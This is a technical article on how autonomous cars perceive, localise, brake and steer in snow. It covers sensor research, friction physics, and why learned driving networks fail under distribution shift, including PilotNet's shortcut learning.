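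Detection in snow also depends on the training data. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) tested a lidar detector on snowy scans from CADC and found that it detected every type of object much better when its training data included real CADC scans as well as clear-weather ones. The snowy scans evidently still contained much of the information needed to find the objects. Some of the improvement could come from adapting to CADC's lidar rather than to snow, since that lidar has half as many beams as the one used for KITTI.

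### Why radar gets through, and what it misses

Most car radars use waves about 4 millimetres long, roughly 4,000 times the wavelength of a typical lidar. Snowflakes are large and white enough to reflect laser pulses, but dry flakes reflect very little radar and absorb almost none, because they are mostly air and their ice crystals are much thinner than the radar's wavelength. Liquid water absorbs radar much more strongly, so wet slush on the radar's cover is a bigger problem than dry snow in the air.

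Radar captures less detail than lidar. The spinning radar on a University of Toronto research car has an angular resolution of 0.9 degrees, compared with 0.2 degrees for the car's lidar. At 50 metres, those angles span 79 and 17 centimetres, so two pedestrians side by side may appear as one object in the radar data. Many radars also provide little or no information about height, although newer "4D" units measure it.

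*RADE-Net* (2026) compares detectors across weather conditions. Detectors that used lidar performed best in normal weather but much worse in fog, rain, sleet and snow, where the radar-only RADE-Net did better than they did in almost every category. RADE-Net still detected pedestrians and bicycles poorly, because they reflect little radar and appear less often in the data.

The radar detectors scored better in bad weather than in normal weather. Snow can't improve a radar signal, so the bad-weather recordings probably contained easier scenes, which may also affect radar's apparent advantage over lidar.

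### Finding the lane on a stored map

A car doesn't have to detect a lane line if it knows where it is on a map that contains the line. A standard US highway lane is 3.6 metres wide and a typical car is 1.7 metres wide, which leaves about a metre on each side. Ordinary GPS isn't accurate enough to keep a car within that margin. Many driverless cars therefore find their position by comparing what their sensors measure with a detailed map made on an earlier drive.

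Burnett, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Ready for Radar to Replace Lidar in All-Weather Mapping*, tested this with lidar and radar on an 8-kilometre route in Toronto. They built the map from one drive in November 2020 and located the car on six later drives, one of them in a snowstorm. The recordings come from the dataset presented in *Boreas* (2022), which covers over 350 kilometres of driving on a route repeated over one year.

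The software first estimates the car's position from the car's recent movement. It then pairs each point in the new scan with the nearest point on the map, and shifts and turns the scan to bring the pairs closer together. It repeats the pairing and adjustment until the scan stops moving. The scan's final placement on the map gives the car's position.

Flakes could spoil the match, so the lidar software first looks for flat surfaces. It measures how widely the neighbours of each point spread in different directions and calculates a score:

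s = 1 − λ_min ÷ λ_max

λ_max is the spread in the widest direction and λ_min the spread in the narrowest. Points on a wall have almost no spread at right angles to it, so s is close to 1. Flakes scatter in every direction, which makes s smaller. The software keeps only points with a score above 0.95, and later ignores pairs that fit badly.

Lidar was more accurate than radar in the snowstorm, although the team had expected the opposite. The typical sideways error was 2.3 centimetres with lidar and 4.8 with radar, even though ice blocked about a quarter of the lidar's view. The error was 9.5 centimetres when the software matched radar scans to a lidar map, a method that would suit companies that already have lidar maps. Any of these errors would leave a car well inside its lane.

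Lidar's error had been larger, at 6 centimetres, on a drive eight days after the mapping. The reference positions were accurate only to within 2 to 4 centimetres, so a difference of a centimetre or two means little.

The radar in this test was a rotating research unit. *Automotive-Radar-Based 50-cm Urban Positioning* (2020) used the cheaper radar found on production cars, which produces sparse, cluttered data, and reports errors within 50 centimetres 95% of the time. A 50-centimetre error would use up about half of the spare space in a lane.

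### Snowbanks and roads without landmarks

Snow that stays on the ground turned out to matter more than falling snow. In *Boreas Road Trip*, Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026) found that their lidar system did unexpectedly badly on some drives through a Toronto suburb, all of which took place after a big snowstorm, when snowbanks lined the road. The map was made on a clear day, so the software was trying to match the top of the snow to the ground in the map.

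The vertical error rose from 3.0 to 18.9 centimetres, and the car's estimated tilt became less accurate. The sideways error rose only from 1.4 to 2.5 centimetres, too little to affect lane-following in practice. A map made with snowbanks present cut the vertical error on snowbank drives to 5.6 centimetres, but it matched clear days poorly. A fleet could update its map after each storm if some cars can drive safely before the update.

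House walls, which give the same lidar readings in January and July, probably kept the suburban drives from failing. Robots in places without buildings have done worse. *Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests* (2021) reports that settled snow caused problems for the robot's lidar, rather than the falling snow the researchers had expected. Deep in the woods, where there was little else to match, the robot lost its position and ran into vegetation. *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation* (2025) reports that lidar matching failed beside ploughed banks up to three metres high. Radar matching worked better there, but went wrong when the vehicle tilted on uneven snow and the radar's flat scan no longer lined up with the map.

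These methods can fail on some roads even without snow. On an elevated highway, Lisus and colleagues' lidar and radar systems both failed on all four test drives. The barriers beside the road look the same for long stretches, so a scan matches the map almost equally well in many places. Both systems worked on all four drives on another highway. But a long, even snowbank could make such a road harder to match to the map, because it looks the same along its length and can cover the posts and signs that distinguish one stretch from another.

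### Reading the ground under the road

Snow hardly changes the soil beneath a road. Cornick, Koechling and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed a ground-penetrating radar that locates a car from what lies under it. In *Autonomous Navigation in Inclement Weather based on a Localizing Ground Penetrating Radar* (2020), Ort, Gilitschenski and Rus then used it to steer a Toyota Prius without using cameras or lidar to find the car's position.

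The radar works at 100 to 400 megahertz, a far lower frequency than an ordinary car radar, and its waves reach two or three metres into the ground. Rocks, roots and boundaries between soil layers reflect part of the signal. A row of antennas under the back of the car produces 11 columns of 369 values each, like a narrow picture of the ground. A human drives the route first to record the map. Later, the software compares each new picture A with the map picture B for many possible positions:

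r = Σ(A × B) ÷ √(ΣA² × ΣB²)

The sums run over all the values in the pictures. The result r is 1 when the two patterns are the same and near 0 when they have nothing in common. The software picks the position with the highest r.

VentureBeat reports that, compared with clear weather, the error was about an inch (2.5 centimetres) in snow and 5.5 inches (14 centimetres) in rain. Rain soaks into the ground and changes the reflections, and melting snow would presumably do the same. Road salt may also cause trouble, because salty water conducts electricity and weakens radio waves. The tests covered 17 kilometres, and the team never had to take the wheel in six months, but they were driving on a closed country road.

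The sensor is 1.5 metres wide and can't shrink much without losing resolution. According to MIT News, the maps could not yet handle multi-lane roads or intersections. The system also doesn't detect other vehicles, so a car would still need its usual sensors.

### When the mapped lane is the wrong place

Suppose a car can use a map to position itself within 3 centimetres of the middle of its lane on a three-lane highway. Overnight snow has covered the lines, and traffic has worn two pairs of wheel tracks where there are normally three lanes. The middle of the mapped lane may now be a ridge of loose snow between the tracks. Driving there would give the car less grip and put it partly in the path of vehicles on either side. More accurate positioning wouldn't help, because the car's position is already accurate to within a few centimetres.

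To follow the tracks as human drivers do, a car has to detect them and predict that other drivers will stay in them. It also has to recognise when they lead somewhere it shouldn't go, such as an exit or where somebody slid off the road. The map still helps with this, because it shows the hard shoulder and the ditch.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* lists tyre tracks as one of the winter road types that the company's driverless cars must handle. It also mentions that the cars draw conclusions from how other road users behave. Waymo gives no figures on how often its cars choose correctly between the lane and the tracks.

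### Giving a damaged sensor less weight

Combining data from several sensors is called sensor fusion. If the camera has slush on the left half of its lens, a good fusion system should rely on lidar for the blocked area and keep using the right half of the image. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network designed to do this.

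They trained it with software that damages clean camera images and lidar scans, for example by adding mud to the lens or blocking a wedge of the lidar's view. The software records where it did the damage and how severe it was, so the network can learn to estimate the unreliability V of each small region. The network then multiplies the data from that region by a weight:

weight = e^(−ηV)

The network learns a positive number η, which sets how quickly the weight falls. An undamaged region has a V close to the low level of a clean image and keeps most of its influence, while a badly damaged region keeps almost none. The network also divides overall weight between the camera and the lidar, but gives each at least 15%, because a mostly ruined image may still show a traffic light.

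Tao and colleagues tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 36 routes. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction.

| Damaged sensor | Damaged sensor alone | Camera and lidar, equal weight | TransFuser (earlier fusion network) | Reliability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 18.4 | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
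| Lidar | 16.8 | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | – | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The benefit of a second sensor depended on how the network combined the two. When the network gave them equal weight, adding an undamaged lidar to a damaged camera didn't help at all.

None of the networks came close to a perfect score of 100, and the scores varied by about five to seven points, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain. The faults were also artificial, and most were of the same kinds used to train the network, though their severity and the routes were new. Real snow degrades the data from both sensors at once, changes from second to second, and also covers the road.

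### Keeping the sensors clear

When ice covers all the sensors, no weighting can recover their data, so carmakers also need heaters and cleaners. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars with overlapping views around the car (Waymo, 2024). Waymo can fit different cleaning equipment to cars in colder places. According to the company's all-weather post, the cleaning system includes heating elements meant to keep the car from having to pull over whenever its sensors ice up.

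In February, Waymo (2026) announced that this system would begin driving without a human behind the wheel. The post describes 17-megapixel cameras with built-in cleaning, lidar that works better in heavy road spray, and new radar software for rain and snow. Lidar and radar are meant to compensate when something limits a camera's view. This is the company's own description, and it includes no detection rates in snow or figures on how often the cleaning fails.

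### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla relies on cameras for its driver assistance and its robotaxis, and stopped fitting radar to most of its new cars in 2021. It argues that people drive by sight on roads designed for sight, so a good enough network with cameras should do the same, at a lower cost. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also argued that extra sensors make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which reading to use when they conflict.

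Some evidence supports this view. NVIDIA's PilotNet followed a snowy road in New Jersey with one camera and no map, which shows that a camera can sometimes be enough when snow covers the lane lines. The equal-weight network in Tao and colleagues' test is a fair example of the problem Musk describes, because a bad sensor made a good one less useful. Cars also need cameras to read traffic lights. The lidar-only network in the same test often ran red lights because lidar can't detect their colour.

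But engineers can probably reduce the disagreement between sensors. Better weighting of the same two sensors more than doubled the equal-weight network's score in the same simulator. The comparison with human sight is also less reassuring in snow, because people drive badly in it. An older Waymo post cites a US Department of Transportation estimate that weather contributes to 21% of the country's crashes.

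The best evidence for extra sensors comes from moments when a camera records nothing useful, as in the nine K-Radar sequences where the image is completely obscured. Radar still measures the distance to the lorry ahead then. Burnett and colleagues also used lidar to locate their car to within a few centimetres in a snowstorm, whereas matching camera images to a map remains difficult when a place looks very different from before. US regulators have investigated Tesla's system over crashes in poor visibility, but we can't tell from the crashes alone whether lidar or radar would have prevented them.

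The case for using lidar and radar in snow is stronger than the case for driving without them, as long as the software can detect when each sensor is unreliable. But the evidence comes from simulation and tests of separate parts. Neither Tesla nor Waymo appears to have published a direct test, which would compare how one car drives through the same real snow with and without its lidar and radar.

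## How snow and ice change braking and steering

A car that has found its lane under the snow still has to follow it and stop when the traffic ahead stops. Both depend on friction between the tyres and the road. *Pavement Friction for Road Safety* (2023), a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, lists steering, braking and acceleration as manoeuvres that need enough friction. Snow and ice reduce the friction available for all three.

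### Friction, braking distance and cornering speed

The friction coefficient, μ, is the largest force a tyre can pass to the road, divided by the load on the tyre. A tyre carrying 4,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 400 kilograms, can brake with up to 3,200 newtons when μ is 0.8 but only 400 newtons when μ is 0.1.

The brakes can slow a car by at most μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A heavier car needs more force to stop, but its weight also presses the tyres harder onto the road, so the mass cancels out. On a level road, the shortest braking distance from speed v is:

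d = v² ÷ (2μg)

In a bend of radius r, the tyres have to supply a sideways acceleration of v²/r, which can't exceed μg either. The highest possible speed is therefore:

v = √(μgr)

The friction values below come from HPWizard's *Tire friction and rolling resistance coefficients*, a reference page on a private website. The peak value applies while a braked wheel is still turning, and the sliding value applies once the wheel has locked. The last two columns use peak values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1.

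| Surface | Peak μ | Sliding μ | Braking distance from 50 km/h | Highest speed in a bend of 50 m radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.80–0.90 | 0.75 | 12 m | 71 km/h |
| Wet asphalt | 0.50–0.70 | 0.45–0.60 | 16 m | 62 km/h |
| Hard-packed snow | 0.20 | 0.15 | 49 m | 36 km/h |
| Ice | 0.10 | 0.07 | 98 m | 25 km/h |

These distances cover only the travel after the brakes are fully on. A one-second reaction time adds another 14 metres on every surface. To stop within the dry-road distance of 12 metres, a car would have to slow to 25 km/h on packed snow and about 18 km/h on ice.

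A small drop in friction lengthens the braking distance much more on ice than on asphalt. The distance grows by half a metre if μ falls from 0.80 to 0.77, but by 42 metres if it falls from 0.10 to 0.07 because the wheels have locked. *Tire/Ice Friction Values* (1996) gives 0.10 as the customary figure for a locked wheel on ice, but reports large percentage variations in three years of tests with different tyres and temperatures. Wallman and Åström's *Friction measurement methods and the correlation between road friction and traffic safety* adds that every country has its own instruments, so friction values from different countries are not directly comparable.

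Automatic emergency braking usually doesn't account for snow or ice. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026) explains that current systems calculate the time to a collision as if the road were dry, so that they don't brake unnecessarily. Suppose a car with such a system began braking fully 12 metres from a stationary car, the last point at which it could stop in time on a dry road. It would hit the stationary car at 43 km/h on packed snow and 47 km/h on ice.

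A car that brakes in a bend has to divide its grip between the two jobs:

√(F_braking² + F_cornering²) ≤ μ × load

At 30 km/h in the 50-metre bend on packed snow, cornering uses 71% of the available grip. Because braking and cornering forces act at right angles, 71% is also left for braking. At 36 km/h cornering uses all the grip, so a driver who brakes will slide.

### One steering angle, several paths

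At walking pace, a car goes where its front wheels point. If L is the distance between the axles and δ the angle of the front wheels, the radius of the car's path is:

r = L ÷ tan δ

A car with 2.8 metres between its axles and its front wheels turned by 3.2 degrees follows a circle of 50 metres radius. The formula for this radius doesn't include friction, and it holds only while the tyres hardly slip sideways. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the limit for such formulas as a sideways acceleration of 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. On this circle, the car reaches that limit at about 50 km/h on dry asphalt, 25 km/h on packed snow and 18 km/h on ice.

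Above those speeds, the wheel angle predicts the car's path less and less accurately. At 50 km/h on packed snow, the tightest curve a car can follow has a radius of 98 metres, however far the wheels turn. If the car enters the 50-metre bend at that speed, it will be about a metre off course after one second, which is enough to take it from the middle of a standard US highway lane to the edge.

If a network outputs only a steering angle and was trained almost entirely on recordings from roads with good grip, its angles are correct only for good grip. When the car runs wide in a snowy bend, the next image shows it off-centre, and the network steers further into the bend, as it was trained to. This correction works on asphalt, but on snow the front tyres may already be sliding, and turning them further then adds no sideways force. If the tyres reach a bare patch while still turned, the car can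 swerve inwards. Slowing down earlier would have helped, but this kind of network doesn't control the speed.

This weakness was among NVIDIA's reasons for making PilotNet output a path instead. Bojarski and colleagues also wanted an output that showed where the car was about to go and was easier to combine with obstacle detection. Human labellers tagged the training data by road condition, but the only tags the group mentions are dry and wet, which distinguish levels of grip only roughly.

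### A path the car can't follow

A controller that receives a path can measure how the car responds and adjust the steering to stay on it, which compensates for moderate differences between surfaces. But the controller cannot increase grip, and PilotNet's path does not specify a speed. If the path follows the 50-metre bend and the car arrives on packed snow at 50 km/h, no steering command will keep the car on the path.

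At 50 km/h, the car doesn't need to slow down for the bend on dry asphalt, but it needs 24 metres of full braking to slow to the cornering limit on packed snow and 73 metres on ice. The system that chooses the speed therefore needs a good estimate of the friction well before the car reaches the bend.

### Estimating friction from the wheels

Measuring road friction is hard even with special equipment. Finland, Norway and Sweden use friction measurements as a quality standard for clearing winter roads, but *Winter Maintenance Performance Measurement Using Friction Testing* (Zein, 2009) reports that their road agencies find friction difficult to measure. A car on the highway has to measure it with the sensors it already carries.

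The traditional method uses wheel slip, the difference between how fast a wheel is turning and how fast the car is moving:

slip = (Rω − v) ÷ v

Slip compares a wheel's rolling speed, Rω, with the car's speed, v, where R is the wheel's radius and ω is its speed of rotation. A freely rolling wheel has a slip of 0, and a locked one has a slip of −1. As the driver brakes harder, slip and braking force both grow until the force peaks, and this peak gives the friction coefficient. Before the peak, measurements of slip and force contain little information about where it will be. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, therefore calls friction "weakly observable" before the peak.

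Following a lane on a highway almost never takes close to the most friction the tyres can provide. A car going through a bend of one kilometre radius at 100 km/h needs a friction coefficient of only 0.08, which both packed snow and asphalt provide. The car can therefore hold its lane on snow for many kilometres without any sign that its braking distance has quadrupled.

Some engineers have tried to estimate grip from the small amount of slip in normal driving, because slip tends to grow with force at different rates on different surfaces. Ojala describes these readings as noisy, and the rate doesn't always match the grip. Hariharan and colleagues note that tyre temperature, wear and inflation pressure also affect the rate.

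Ojala's own method, FrictionMap, estimates friction after the drive. It combines the recorded sensor readings with a simple model of the car to reconstruct the forces on the tyres. It keeps only the moments when slip exceeded 0.15, because the tyres were then probably at their limit, and selects the five highest friction values from every 20 metres of road. It then fits a smooth curve to those values and estimates the uncertainty at each point.

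In a simulated drive over patches of different friction, FrictionMap's average error was 0.050, compared with 0.103 to 0.288 for methods that estimate friction during the drive. The better of these methods ignored readings taken when the slip was too small to be informative. Even FrictionMap's error would matter on snow. If the true friction coefficient is 0.2 and the estimate is off by 0.05, the predicted braking distance from 50 km/h could be 39 or 66 metres instead of the actual 49.

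Ojala made the simulated car accelerate, brake and steer sharply so that there would be something to measure, and expects the method to work less well in ordinary driving. It also requires the car to have already reached its grip limit on the road it is on, which is undesirable with passengers aboard.

Hariharan and colleagues, from the tyre maker Goodyear and the University of Illinois, tried to detect slippery roads without relying on hard braking or steering. They recorded data from an electric car on winter tyres, driven mostly gently, for about 10 hours on snow and ice and 20 hours on dry or damp roads. They used readings from an optical sensor as the correct answers for their models. One model used four quantities calculated from four seconds of wheel speed and acceleration data. The other, a neural network, used two seconds of 13 raw signals, including wheel speeds, steering angle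 and acceleration.

The first model recognised 92% of the slippery samples and the network 89%. These figures are probably too high. A new sample started every tenth of a second, so consecutive samples were nearly identical. The team assigned samples individually to training or testing, so the models may have been trained on near copies of the test samples. On separate drives, both models could recognise snow and rarely misclassified dry roads as snow, but the team gives no error rates for those drives.

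The software also combines its most recent 30 results to keep the output steady, which delays detection by about three seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 42 metres in that time. The models put snow and ice in the same category, although a car needs twice the distance to stop on ice as on snow. The tests excluded slush and changes from one surface to another.

### Estimating friction further ahead

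Every method based on the wheels can detect ice only once a tyre is on it. Cameras, weather data and reports from other cars can give an earlier warning.

Ojala and Seppänen (2023), in *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation*, trained a network to estimate road grip from windscreen camera images, using an optical road sensor's readings as the correct answers. The network outputs a range as well as a single value, which is useful because overestimating grip is much more dangerous than underestimating it. If the range runs from 0.1 to 0.3, a cautious planner would drive as if grip were 0.1, and at worst the car would be slower than necessary.

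In *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features* (2024), Ojala and Alamikkotervo trained a neural network to estimate friction from roadside camera images. They used 48,791 images from 58 cameras in Finland, paired with readings from nearby optical friction sensors, and tested the network on stations left out of the training data. Its average error was 0.150 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.166 for the best of five other networks. An error of 0.150 is about 0.11 on the sensors' own scale of 0.09 to 0.82, as large as the difference between packed snow and ice. Some of the error may come from the sensor readings used as labels, because a few cameras were up to 1.5 kilometres from their sensor.

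Sorting roads into categories seems to be easier than estimating their grip. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) cites work by Khan and Ahmed in which a network separated dry, snowy and wet or slushy roads in Wyoming with at least 97% accuracy. But roads classed as "snowy" vary widely in grip. Black ice is even harder for a camera to identify because the dark road shows through it.

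The same paper cites two studies that identified wet, dry, icy and snow-covered roads with over 90% accuracy by combining camera images with measurements from roadside weather stations. Before a car sets off, a forecast of freezing temperatures after rain is a good reason to expect ice somewhere along the route, but it can't show which bends will be icy.

Other cars can report how slippery a road is. *Assessment of Connected Vehicle Friction Measurement Data* (2024), from Aurora, a partnership of highway agencies, describes trials of friction reports from ordinary connected cars in Colorado, Pennsylvania and Utah in the winter of 2023–24. Each car reported an upper and a lower limit for the friction, and the software combined the reports every 10 minutes for each 75 feet (23 metres) of road. Combining reports helps when cars are driven too gently to measure the friction precisely. One car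 may have braked just hard enough to show that the friction is at least 0.3, while another skidded nearby and showed that it is at most 0.4.

According to the report by NIRA Dynamics, the company that supplies the data, the pooled data detected slippery roads well enough to help officials set temporary speed limits. The report lists the loss of coverage during slippery periods as one of the project's challenges. A vehicle also has to drive over ice before the system can detect it, and water can freeze between one reading and the next.

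A friction value from one car doesn't automatically apply to another. In field tests on ice and snow, Vinnova's Swedish project *Tyre road friction correlation to enable autonomous driving* needed separate conversions for three types of winter tyre. A car on summer tyres that relied on a friction value from a car with studded tyres could badly underestimate its braking distance.

Waymo combines several of these methods. The company says its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less traction. Each car also shares its measurements with the rest of the fleet in its city. Waymo gives no accuracy figures for any of this.

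### Networks that adapt to a different car

A good friction estimate helps only if the driving software uses it. Research on networks that adapt to changed vehicle dynamics (how a car responds to steering, power and braking) has mostly dealt with different cars on similar roads.

In *MVAdapt*, Oh and Park (2026) tested a network that had learned to drive one simulated saloon car and scored over 80 out of 100 with it. With 27 other vehicles, its average score fell to 19. The network outputs a path for a separate controller to follow, so outputting a path was not enough to make it drive other vehicles well. A controller tuned to each vehicle might have done better than the single one used throughout, but some paths that are safe for a small car are impossible or dangerous for a large one.

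One solution gives the network a description of the vehicle, including its size, mass, wheelbase, engine power and gears. A small added network combines this description with features of the scene before choosing the path. After training on about a million images from the 27 vehicles, the modified network scored 78 on average. On 31 vehicles that weren't in the training data, it scored 63, compared with 29 for the original network.

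The description doesn't include tyre friction, so the added network receives the same input for a car on ice as for the same car on dry asphalt. These scores are therefore not evidence of adaptation to low friction. Friction would also be harder to provide as an input than wheelbase, which is fixed for each car, because grip can change several times in a single bend.

Li and colleagues instead use two models in a system that learns to drive by predicting what will happen next. One predicts how the car responds to its controls, and the other predicts how the surroundings change as the car moves. If the car changes, only the first model needs replacing, and the driving policy can then be trained further on predictions from both models. In simulation, they found that correcting the steering and pedal commands alone was not enough after a drastic change in the car, which is further evidence that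 a better controller can't solve every problem.

This approach could suit snow, because a slippery road also changes how the car responds. But its equations for the car's motion have no friction term, and equations of this type become inaccurate when the car's lateral acceleration exceeds 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between the tires and the road and g is gravitational acceleration. The equations could represent ice as weak brakes and unresponsive steering, but they could not represent a skid.

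The research closest to real skidding is on drifting, in which a driver deliberately makes the rear tyres slide through a bend. Oh and Park mention *One Model to Drift Them All*, in which a single model learned to drift two real cars and adapted to each as it drove. The model controlled the cars at the limit of their tyres' grip, which is much easier to reach on snow, but it was designed only for drifting and can't drive in traffic.

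## Why learned driving may not carry over to new conditions

A snowy road differs in more than grip from the recordings a driving network learned from. Whether the network still drives well there depends on what it learned in training, and a good score on ordinary roads is weaker evidence of that than it seems.

### What a low average error guarantees

Training adjusts a network until its average error over the recorded situations is low. Let ℓ(x) be the network's error in situation x, for example the gap between its steering and the correct steering, and let p(x) be how often that situation occurs in the training distribution. The expected error is then:

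R_p = Σ p(x) × ℓ(x)

The sum runs over all situations. A snowy winter replaces p with a different distribution, q, and the expected error becomes:

R_q = Σ q(x) × ℓ(x)

Even if the network's error in each situation stays the same, the two sums can be very different, because they weight the situations differently. A situation that never occurs in training has a p(x) of zero, so R_p is the same whether the network handles it perfectly or steers into a ditch.

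If every snowy situation turns up in training at least occasionally, R_p does set a limit on R_q:

R_q ≤ R_p × (the largest value of q(x) ÷ p(x))

Suppose snow makes up 0.1% of the training distribution and all of the new one, with the same mix of snowy situations in both. Snow is then 1,000 times as common in the new distribution, so a network with an average training error of 0.05% could have an error of 50% there.

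In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) writes a network's error in new conditions as its error in the training conditions plus an extra term for the change of distribution. More recordings from the training conditions can reduce the first error without shrinking the extra term. Zhao gives three reasons why the extra term may be large: the training data may not cover the new inputs, the right answers may follow a different rule, or the network may rely on a cue that worked only in training.

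### An average that hides the snow

A car's average failure rate can be low even if it fails often in snow. In an invented example, a car fails once per 10,000 km in dry weather and once per 20 km in snow, and 0.1% of its driving is in snow. Over 100,000 km, it fails about 10 times on 99,900 dry kilometres and 5 times on 100 snowy ones. Its overall rate is about one failure per 6,700 km, although its failure rate in snow is 500 times its rate in dry weather.

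Knowing how much of the driving was in snow doesn't help much in working out how often the car fails there. The overall failure rate would be the same whether all 15 failures happened in snow, an average of one every 6.7 km, or none did.

The average also gives engineers little reason to work on snow. Halving the dry failures would remove five of the 15 failures, as many as making the car perfect in snow. Dry recordings are far easier to collect, so a team trying to improve the average would probably collect more of those. The network's training is also biased toward dry roads. If snow had made up 0.1% of NVIDIA's 72 hours of recordings, the network would have had about four minutes of it to learn from.

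If the same car moves to a city where 10% of its driving is in snow, it will have about 509 failures per 100,000 km, or about one every 200 km. Only the proportion of each kind of driving has changed, and Zhao calls this change subpopulation shift.

### What theory can promise

Researchers have tried to limit the extra error by measuring how different the two sets of conditions are. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for programs that answer yes-or-no questions:

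new error ≤ training error + distance between the distributions + difference in the right answers

A set of inputs can have a different probability under each of the two distributions, and the distance is twice the largest such difference. For example, if no training image shows a white road and every new image does, the distance is 2. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

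Their improved bound measures the distance between two conditions by counting only the differences that matter to the type of program in use. It also includes λ, the combined error of the best single program for both conditions. If λ is large, no program of that type does well in both, and training on dry roads can't be expected to produce one that works in snow. If λ is small, a good program exists, but the bound still depends on the distance. The group estimates this distance by training a second program to tell the two sets of inputs apart. Snowy roads are easy to tell from dry ones, so the distance would probably be large and the bound weak for snow too.

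A program can fail in new conditions even if the right answer for each image never changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with 12 points on a line, numbered 0 to 11. The right answer is "yes" for even numbers and "no" for odd ones. The program can choose only a cut-off, and answers "yes" below it and "no" above it. If the training data contain only the odd points, the program can get all of them right with a cut-off between 0 and 1. With the same cut-off, it gets five of the six even points wrong.

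Real networks are much more flexible than a single cut-off, so the example can't be used to predict how they will drive in snow. But it does show that a fixed rule and a perfect training score don't guarantee correct answers on new inputs, even ones right next to the training inputs.

### Three changes that snow brings

Snow can change what the road looks like, what the car should do and how the car responds. A network that handles one of these changes may still fail because of another.

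Sometimes only the road's appearance changes. On an empty road with a dusting of snow, the middle of the lane is still the right place to drive, but the network has to recognise it in a whiter image. Zhao uses the standard term covariate shift for cases in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not.

A heavier snowfall may also change the right action. A car that should have kept to the middle of the lane yesterday may need to follow the wheel tracks today. Whether this counts as a new rule, which Zhao calls concept shift, depends on the network's input. A camera image shows the tracks, so a single rule could cover both days: follow the tracks where traffic has worn them, and the lane everywhere else. The network may never have had to learn the part about tracks. But if it receives only the position of the mapped lane from a separate module, the same input requires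 different steering on different days.

Even in the full camera image, black ice may look like an ordinary wet road, but the car has to take bends much more slowly on it. If the images are the same, a network can't learn to choose the right speed from them, however many it trains on. It needs other information, such as the temperature or a friction report from another car.

Neither R_p nor R_q depends on how the car responds to its controls, because each answer is scored separately, regardless of where it takes the car. An open-loop test on snowy recordings therefore can't detect this problem. It can show whether the network recognises the road and would steer as the human did, but not whether the car would have followed that steering.

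An engineer could add artificial snow to summer recordings to help the network handle the appearance of snowy roads. But the correct answers in its training data would still come from someone driving in summer, so the network would learn to steer on a snowy road as if it were summer, and to drive at summer speed if it also controlled the speed.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but may not do so in other conditions. Zhao describes a simple model with one stable feature, which always indicates the right answer, and one shortcut, whose reliability varies from place to place.

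Suppose a network can steer by the edge of the road, which it reads correctly 90% of the time, or by a row of banners, which gives the right answer 98% of the time on the training course. Training will favour the banners because they cut the error rate from 10% to 2%. If someone moves the banners so that they are right only half the time, the error rate rises to 50%, while a network that used the road edge would still be wrong 10% of the time. As long as the banners stay in the same place in every recording, nothing in the data shows that they are unreliable.

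NVIDIA's PilotNet seems to have had a similar problem at the 2017 CES trade show in Las Vegas. The team set up a closed course just before Christmas, during an unusual spell of rain, and tuned the car with recordings made there. The car drove worse when the sun came out. As the show approached, the fencing and banners around the course changed, and the car failed to stay in its lanes. The team quickly retrained the network on site, using recordings with different lighting and different objects around the edge of the course. The car then drove well for the rest of the event, carrying hundreds of passengers.

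The most likely explanation is that the network had been steering partly by the banners and fences, though Bojarski and colleagues report no test that would confirm this. Sunshine was the unfamiliar condition for this network, although most drivers would call it easier than rain. PilotNet's predecessor, DAVE, tended to drive towards the sun when it was low.

The team established the cause of a later problem much more firmly. NVIDIA warped recorded images for both training and simulation, which distorted upright objects such as lamp posts. An image needed no warping when the simulated car was exactly where the human driver had been. The human's path was also the one the network was meant to follow, so the network could do well by steering towards wherever the distortion was smallest.

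In mid-2019, simulator scores kept rising while driving on real roads became less stable. The team got its first clue after accidentally including some recordings of lane changes in the tests. Networks trained only to stay in their lane changed lanes perfectly, because they were following the human driver's path. The team had been choosing network designs by their simulator scores, so it had been selecting the ones that best exploited the distortions.

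To measure the problem, the team drove the same lane of the Garden State Parkway twice, once close to its left edge and once close to its right. It then ran each network in the simulator on both recordings. A network that steers by the road should end up in the same part of the lane both times, while one that steers by the distortions should drift towards the side where the human drove. The score was:

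score = ½ × |(y_L − y_avg) ÷ h_L + (y_R − y_avg) ÷ h_R| × 100%

Here y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the middle of the lane on the two recordings, y_avg is the average of y_L and y_R, and h_L and h_R are the human driver's distances. Left counts as positive and right as negative. If the human drove 1 metre to each side and the network drifted half a metre to the same side as the human each time, the score is 50%. Because y_avg is subtracted, a network that drives too far left by the same amount on both recordings scores 0%.

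Networks trained to follow the human driver's path often scored above 50%. Scores fell below 5% when networks were trained to follow the labelled middle of the lane instead. Drivers stray from the middle, so an undistorted image no longer meant that the car was in the right place. Bojarski and colleagues describe the road driving that followed as excellent.

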